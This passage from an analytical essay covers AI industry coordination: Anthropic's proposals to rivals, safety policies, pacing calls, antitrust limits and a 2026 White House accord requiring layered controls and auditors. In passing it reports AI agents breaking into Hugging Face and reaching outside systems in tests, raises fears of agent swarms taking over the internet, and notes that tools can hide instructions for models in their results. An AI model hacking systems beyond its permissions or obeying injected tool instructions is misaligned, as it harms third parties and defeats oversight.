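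Some employees of Anthropic's rivals backed it in court. Lin cites a brief by 38 people from major AI companies, who argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington, in their personal capacities. Protests by Google's engineers had led the company to abandon Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, in 2018, but employee opposition did not stop it from signing with the Pentagon in 2026.

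Four technology trade associations, including TechNet, also supported Anthropic, but they mainly objected to the government's methods. They said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A company can hold that view and still think Anthropic was wrong about autonomous weapons. Former judges, retired officers and civil liberties groups also filed briefs for Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's list of filings includes no brief from a rival frontier developer in its own name.

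### Whether there was a common position to break

Before the dispute, the companies shared some concerns, but nothing suggests that they had promised one another to refuse unrestricted use. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, a claim that suited his negotiating position. Sources told Axios that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of those concerns. xAI accepted unrestricted use before Anthropic's deadline.

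The developers' situation resembled a prisoner's dilemma. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the leading American models on its classified networks. But once one company refused, the others could win its work by accepting. Anthropic's example couldn't remove this incentive, because its refusal gave competitors more work to win. The developer least worried about military use could undermine the others' position, as the least worried firm does in the race models.

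The pressure probably made a common position among the companies less likely to form, though it didn't break an existing one. OpenAI and Google were still undecided in February and could see what might happen to Anthropic for refusing. The department, a dominant buyer, dealt with each company separately. By May, about four months after Hegseth's order, it had a nearly uniform term in its agreements with all of them except Anthropic. This saved the department from negotiating different restrictions with each supplier, but it didn't standardise how anyone tests a model for military use, even though the declaration that the United States had promoted to other armies called for testing.

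OpenAI's later statement suggests that the developers' views are still fairly close. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, and Amodei wants regulation that covers every American frontier developer. If Congress prohibited the uses Anthropic objected to, "any lawful use" would exclude them for every supplier, and no company could win a contract by offering to allow them.

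## Anthropic's proposals to its competitors

Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept its terms, and it has even fewer ways to compel its competitors. It has nevertheless proposed three standards to them: a protocol for connecting models to other software, a policy that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, and a slower pace of development. Competitors adopted the protocol almost unchanged and the policy with changes. Several have praised the idea of slowing down, but they have not agreed on a limit.

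Anthropic grew enormously between these proposals. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected* put its annualised revenue (a year's income at the current rate) at $9 billion at the end of 2025. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years. The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 are rough estimates, calculated backwards from $9 billion at that rate.

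| Proposal | Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Less than $0.1 billion |
| Model Context Protocol | November 2024 | Just under $1 billion |
| Call to slow development | September 2026 | About $50 billion, as expected for the end of June |

In 2023 a competitor lost almost nothing by ignoring Anthropic. Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that by September 2026 Anthropic was one of two companies that dominated progress at the frontier. Its choices then affected its rivals' choices, because they had to keep up when it sped up and could win customers from it when it slowed down.

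### A protocol for connecting tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To search a company's files or book a flight, it needs a connector, which passes its requests to another program and returns the results. If every model needs a separate connector for every tool, 10 models and 50 tools need 500 connectors. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol to avoid this. Developers implement the protocol once for each model and once for each tool, so 60 implementations are enough.

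OpenAI announced support for the protocol in March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed in April. Anthropic could not force either company to adopt it. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in March at $1.4 billion and its valuation at $61 billion, while investors valued OpenAI at about $300 billion. OpenAI could have promoted its own protocol to many more users than Anthropic had. But Anthropic's protocol was free for anyone to use, and programmers had already written many tools for it. By adopting it, OpenAI got those tools for its own products at little cost.

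OpenAI had no established rival protocol to give up, which removed most of the conflict from the coordination game. Moving first mattered more than size. Companies that adopted the protocol still risked Anthropic later changing it to suit itself, as the Americans did with NATO's rifle ammunition. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had newly set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google had already adopted the protocol by then, so the transfer doesn't explain their decisions, but it made relying on the protocol safer.

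The Model Context Protocol is an integration standard, not a safety standard. It specifies how a model calls a tool, but not whether the model is safe enough to use it. It may also spread some dangers, because a malicious tool that hides instructions in its results can reach models from many companies. Competitors' enthusiasm for the protocol is therefore poor evidence that they would accept a standard that delayed their products.

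### Capability thresholds and their imitators

The Responsible Scaling Policy was more demanding. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. If tests show that a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic must apply its third level of safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. The original policy also committed Anthropic to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

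The policy changed at least one release. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level's precautions for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but took the precautions because it could no longer rule this out.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both kept the principle that dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards, but neither adopted Anthropic's levels. OpenAI graded each type of risk separately, from Low to Critical, and said it would release a model only if every risk was Medium or lower with safeguards in place. In 2025 it cut the scale to two grades, High and Critical. Google DeepMind defined a critical level for each dangerous capability, but its first version was less definite about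 which safeguards each level required.

Amodei would call this a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competitors then feel pressure to match it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates joined Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few candidates had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

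Recruitment was probably the strongest pressure Anthropic could apply in 2023, when it had few customers to influence. But governments were pushing in the same direction. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced its preparedness team a week before the summit. Anthropic seems to have given other developers a template, but much of their reason to use one came from governments.

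Governments also spread the idea to companies that had shown less interest. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published policies around the deadline, xAI published only a draft, and several others missed the deadline.

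### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A company that keeps to such a policy can lose business to one that doesn't. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards, which he considers a relaxation of its commitments. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025.

A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, another such model adds less danger than the first. But if every developer has such a clause, one careless release can lead them all to loosen their safeguards, as in the weak-link game. The clauses could deter a careless release only if the developer expected its rivals to use them and cared about the consequences.

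In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition fits the race models, in which a leader has more to lose by slowing down when a rival is close behind. It also makes the promise much weaker, because developers rarely agree on who is ahead or by how much.

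Anthropic made the pledge when it had little revenue to lose, and dropped it when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Commercial motives may have driven the decision, but faster progress at rivals had also made a lone pause less useful. Either way, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could see that even the company that introduced the pledge was unwilling to keep it on its own.

### The call to slow down

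In June 2026 Anthropic began arguing for a slowdown that would apply to everyone. Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, and co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Less than a week later Amodei called for mandatory government testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Employees of the frontier developers made a similar demand in July. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report more than 1,300 signatures by late September. The letter addressed the government, not the employers, but the employers depend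 on these people and would find them hard to replace.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, took up the employees' phrase. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because models increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

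Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's, to check its training methods and safety practices as well as its finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

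Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this lets others check what Anthropic does without slowing it down, and that every part of the plan that would slow development depended on someone else. The criticism is fair, but hidden progress undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and the evaluators could still help by exposing it. Amodei called the use of evaluators the key to verifying any later promise.

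### Who followed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

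Altman's pledge on evaluators is the clearest case of a competitor following Anthropic's example, because he responded within hours and used the same terms. His support for slowing down is weaker evidence of influence, because an accident at OpenAI, the Hugging Face break-in, had done more to slow the company than anything Anthropic had said. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that OpenAI had already paused some training after the break-in, and Altman said the company had been discussing a slowdown for weeks.

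Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. On this view, each company can decide for itself when to delay a model. Meta was also behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so a common limit might have made it harder for Meta to catch up.

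The American and Chinese governments were less receptive than the companies. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a Cold War playbook, and the state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Part of the proposal is open to that reading, because Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while democracies slowed down, and China would have had to trust a plan meant to keep it behind.

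### What the evaluators can see

By 15 October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had office space, company computers and access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
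| 2 | More information | Its findings, without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | The same as at level 2 |

METR has the third level, and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio has the first. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. But customer data, legally privileged information and model design remain off limits. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

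Thezvi calls the evaluators an excellent commitment by both companies but says that neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised. The limits are understandable because an evaluator who moves between competitors could carry away valuable ideas, though it may need to see some of those ideas to judge a model's dangers. Still, METR has published at least one uncomfortable result. In November it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which is the process Amodei wants to restrain.

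The evaluators could also create a common standard. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose limits on access and redactions. If several companies accepted the same terms, METR would not have to negotiate each arrangement separately, and readers could compare its reports. METR also has less reason than Anthropic to propose terms that favour the company.

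### Anthropic slows down a little

On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay, though he said Anthropic might lengthen its own.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how much better the new model is at research, because the company can keep using the old one. If each model makes research a fifth faster than its predecessor, a company that uses the old model for another 14 days loses a little over two days of progress. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would lose 10 to 15 days. Even the longer wait would do more to prevent an immediate chain of self-improvement than to slow the industry.

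Anthropic gave up more when it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security work during this time and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

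These are visible changes in conduct, so Anthropic has done more than accept its own proposal in name. But a six-week delay gives competitors time to catch up, and Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although other news may have moved them.

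Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project considers these proposals inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary and favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to help bring one about. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

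### Does the leader gain from the rules it proposes?

Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works better for a leading company, which can do more to raise its competitors' standards, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Thezvi is more critical, arguing that Anthropic encourages its rivals both to race towards more powerful AI and to be careful, which is a bad trade if Anthropic's idea of careful isn't careful enough.

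Many critics suspect that the rules would also make Anthropic richer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed a slowdown. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford the rules. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent. By its account, part of METR's funding came from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister.

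The charge is convincing for costs that don't depend on a company's size. A $20 million audit would cost 0.04% of annual revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year, but 10% for one earning $200 million. The charge is also convincing for open models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of cheap copies. A government power to block models that fail a safety test would most burden developers that publish their weights, as the European code's safeguards do. Anthropic would avoid that burden because it doesn't publish the weights of its main models.

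A limit on the speed of development would preserve Anthropic's lead if every developer had to slow down by the same amount, but it could let followers catch up if it applied only above a certain level of capability. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds closer to the first kind of limit.

Anthropic replies that it wants lighter rules for smaller companies, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for reducing the regulatory burden on young companies that are not at the frontier. That would protect most start-ups, but not one that tried to compete with Anthropic directly. Amodei has also answered the claim that he exaggerates the dangers of AI to help his business. He said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* (November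 2025) that some of his warnings could already be verified and that others would depend on the future.

Amodei's November 2026 proposals are better evidence of Anthropic's motives than his assurances. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Amodei instead wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he said that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from liability. Anthropic may still gain from its proposals, but it has not asked for everything that would help it.

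### What antitrust law lets competitors agree

Developers that agree to slow down together may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether the agreements did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm.

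Much safety cooperation should pass the second test. Competitors can test each other's models, share safety methods, and help write technical standards, as long as they don't use this as cover for discussing prices or product plans. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, has an arrangement for sharing safety information.

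Agreeing on the speed of development is harder because slowing down means fewer or later products, which looks like restricting output. Felstead compares four ways to organise a pause after a model fails a safety test.

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause | High, because courts may treat it as a restriction of output |
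| Each developer promises a shared auditor that it will pause if any developer's model fails | Considerable, though objective tests would help the defence |
| A law requires the pause | None |

The shared-auditor problem would arise if Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to stop when METR found a dangerous capability at the other. METR's work inside Anthropic alone doesn't create it.

An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers who argued that competition makes AI unsafe would face a similar obstacle. They could try to show that a common standard benefits competition by making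 their products more trustworthy, but that argument supports shared tests better than a shared limit on the pace of development.

The law also restricts boycotts by groups of competitors. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to cut off suppliers or customers that dealt with a developer that refused to slow down, they would run an additional legal risk. Competing companies are therefore much less free to exclude holdouts than the regulators behind the Basel rules were.

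### The exemption and the lawsuit

Anthropic asked the government in 2024 to clarify which safety cooperation the law allows. In September 2026, Amodei went further and asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. He may have meant that OpenAI would slow down on its own, which is lawful, or that it would coordinate without permission.

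Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the business that includes xAI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI and base their complaint on the companies' public statements. The case looks weak if the plaintiffs have no other evidence. Praising the same idea isn't a contract, and a chief executive who asks for permission to negotiate implies that he hasn't yet negotiated. But the lawsuit gives the companies another reason to be cautious, because their lawyers now have to consider how a court would interpret a public promise to match a rival.

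The request for an antitrust waiver met resistance in Washington. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still described an open debate between those who held that existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion and those who wanted clearer guidance from the enforcement agencies.

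Those who think no exemption is necessary are mostly right about testing, incident reports and technical standards. Their argument is much weaker for agreements on pace, which courts may condemn without considering their purpose. Official guidance would help only partly, because private plaintiffs can sue over conduct the government approves of. Existing law gives joint research and standard-setting some protection, but Holland & Knight consider it only partial for agreements on pace. An effective exemption would therefore probably need an act of Congress. To answer the critics, it would have to exclude agreements on prices, customers and the division of markets.

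If Congress is going to act, it could require the slowdown itself, since a company that pauses because the law requires it doesn't violate antitrust law. A legal limit, unlike a voluntary agreement, would also bind developers that dislike the idea. Amodei acknowledged in September that regulating every American frontier developer would be the most effective method. Because laws take time, he also urged companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By November he was proposing that Congress require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development.

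## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

Congress has not passed a law to audit or slow frontier developers, and presidents of both parties have instead asked the companies for public promises. The Biden administration obtained eight promises from leading developers in 2023. President Trump signed a shorter text with six companies in September 2026, and his officials have since set dates for the companies to carry it out.

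### Eight promises with regulation in the background

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. They promised to red-team their models with outside help, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

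The White House didn't openly threaten the companies, but they could see that regulation might follow. They stated in the commitments that they intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and the White House said it would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". A company could hope to influence the rules by signing, but it couldn't count on avoiding them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump later rescinded that order, but the voluntary commitments stayed in place.

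The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, which closed this gap for companies behind the frontier.

### What the companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how much evidence the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 that they were keeping the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

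| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |
| All | 16 | 53.3% |

OpenAI did best, with evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators. The July 2023 group had a couple of months longer to publish evidence than the September group, but both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the promises were closer to what the July group already did. The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance partly to help companies keep such commitments.

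The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven had no public evidence of any of the three measures involved. The study's abstract gives the average score as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual companies' scores. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws scored next lowest, at 34.4%. That is surprising, because a reward attracts nobody if the company doesn't publicize it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

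Companies did much better on marking AI-generated content. The eight that make audio or images averaged 83.9%, and many of them follow a common industry standard for recording where a file came from. This roughly fits the two basic games, since a company gains from using the same content labels as others but has to pay for better security itself. Secrecy could explain part of the gap, because a company may not want thieves to know how it guards its weights.

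A score of zero means that the researchers found no published evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. A high score doesn't prove that the White House changed anything, either. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they would probably have done so anyway because it helps sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they did differently.

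### A review process that nobody published

Under Trump, the White House first focused on reviewing models before release. In early June 2026 he signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before other partners got them. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that an earlier draft had a much longer review period. By July officials were negotiating with the companies over benchmarks, timetables, and who could use new models at home and abroad.

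The administration also forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Five Democratic senators wrote that OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that customers who feared sudden interruptions might turn to Chinese models. So when officials asked for voluntary cooperation that summer, developers already knew the government could restrict their sales without a published procedure.

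On 4 August the White House presented a finished framework for the reviews to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the meeting. The companies present agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a source familiar with the briefing said that neither condition was clearly defined. Open-weight models seem to be outside it.

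Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models with the government's apparent approval. A secret standard also cannot reduce duplicated effort for developers who haven't read it, because they can't build their tests around it. Keeping some of the tests classified may be reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers.

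### Four layers of control

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and several rivals had called for a slower pace, and Trump had called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, with one page for signatures.

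The accord asks every company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
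3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first three layers repeat the phrase "operating as intended" or something close to it, at least as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This wording limits what an audit can find. Suppose a developer sets an alarm to go off when an agent makes more than 1,000 outside connections in an hour, and the auditor confirms that the alarm works. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network with ten connections would not trigger it, but the control would still have operated as intended. The accord doesn't require the auditor to assess whether 1,000 was a sensible limit.

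The accord also doesn't define a frontier model, specify how often audits must take place, or explain what makes an auditor independent. No audit result obliges a company to delay a release. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and the company doesn't have to show the findings to the government, its competitors or the public. Google, for example, has no means under the accord of learning that Meta's auditor found a serious fault, although Trump said that the companies would "be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

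The second layer resembles the companies' 2023 promise to empower their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of this at only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Even a good internal team can fail to protect anyone if managers ignore it. The board committee is supposed to prevent this, which makes it, along with the auditor, the most useful addition to the 2023 promises.

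In other ways the accord asks for less than the earlier commitments. It leaves out protection of model weights, public reporting, rewards for finding flaws, and information sharing with the government. It follows one recommendation by Wang and colleagues by addressing a narrower group of companies. Their recommendations that commitments be precise and verifiable by the public had no visible influence on the text.

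### Did the government press the companies?

Basu writes that Trump "extracted" the accord, but Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the list of principles themselves. Both accounts could be true, since a government can demand a promise and let companies decide what it says.

It is hard to find a specific threat behind the accord. Several federal AI safety laws had been proposed, but a company that refused to sign on 29 September was unlikely to face one soon. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require audits, license independent assessors, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026). Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to a report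 relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But the House was due to be away until after the midterm elections, and the Senate talks had stalled by the morning of the signing, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Trump also opposed regulation.

The companies had more reason to worry about what the administration could do to them individually. It had restricted Anthropic's foreign sales and shut the company out of military contracts. Nobody has shown that officials mentioned such measures while discussing the accord, but executives would have known about them anyway.

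There is weak evidence that companies could safely refuse to sign the accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting without signing, according to the Hindustan Times. Microsoft and Amazon both train their own models, and both made the commitments of 2023. If the White House had been determined to get every developer's signature, it would probably have pursued theirs, and no report suggests that it has punished them. But it may not have asked them to sign, in which case the missing signatures don't show what happens to a company that refuses.

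There is better evidence that the companies wanted some kind of federal arrangement. In June, OpenAI had published a blueprint for one, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which federal law would adopt recent and pending state rules (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). More than two weeks before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord's third layer added little to what they had already offered.

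Both sides benefited from signing. The companies could tell worried customers and investors that they had accepted oversight, and they gained the president's endorsement of self-regulation as national policy. Trump could respond to the summer's accidents without supporting a law. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start", which suggests that Anthropic had wanted more.

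The companies seem to have sought the government's cover more than the government forced them to act. The clearest sign is that the accord has no deadline, required report to officials or penalty, since a government pressing hard would probably have obtained one of these. This fits Anthropic and OpenAI best. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had made no comparable public promise about outside evaluators, so the accord could change their conduct more, and they may have felt more pressure to sign.

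### The December dates

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. The White House listed SpaceX, which owns xAI. The verbs in the White House's statement vary in strength. The table is based on a Reuters dispatch published by CNA (2026), except for the wording about the roadmap, which comes from Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

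| Deadline | Step | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | They "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | They "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Each "will aim to" |

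The accord uses its weakest verb, "aim", for the committee meeting, even though only the committee would review whether the company has complied with the accord as a whole. A company whose committee first meets in April 2027 will have missed an aim without breaking a commitment. The weaker wording may have an innocent explanation, since managers can hire an auditor on their own but can't dictate when independent directors meet.

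The December steps are also mostly preparations. The companies must hire auditors, but the White House gave no date for the first audit results. The companies must also announce by the end of the year when their technical controls will be ready, but the controls don't have to be ready by then. The auditors will arrive a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. That order could be useful if the auditors help to write demanding standards, though they would later be judging their own advice.

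It is also unclear whether the six companies will have one set of minimum standards or six. The White House called them "internal", which suggests that each company writes its own. The accord separately says that the companies will meet to establish common standards and best practices, but the reported December milestones don't include a deadline for that work. If each company goes its own way, the accord will have produced audits without a shared safety standard, and readers won't be able to compare the results. (Joint work on common standards also carries some antitrust risk, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out.)

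Observers should be able to tell by mid-January whether the accord has changed anyone's conduct. METR has worked inside Anthropic since October, so Anthropic may meet the auditor deadline without doing anything new. An auditor at xAI, Meta or Nvidia that had no such role before September would be much better evidence of a change.

### Who could enforce the promises

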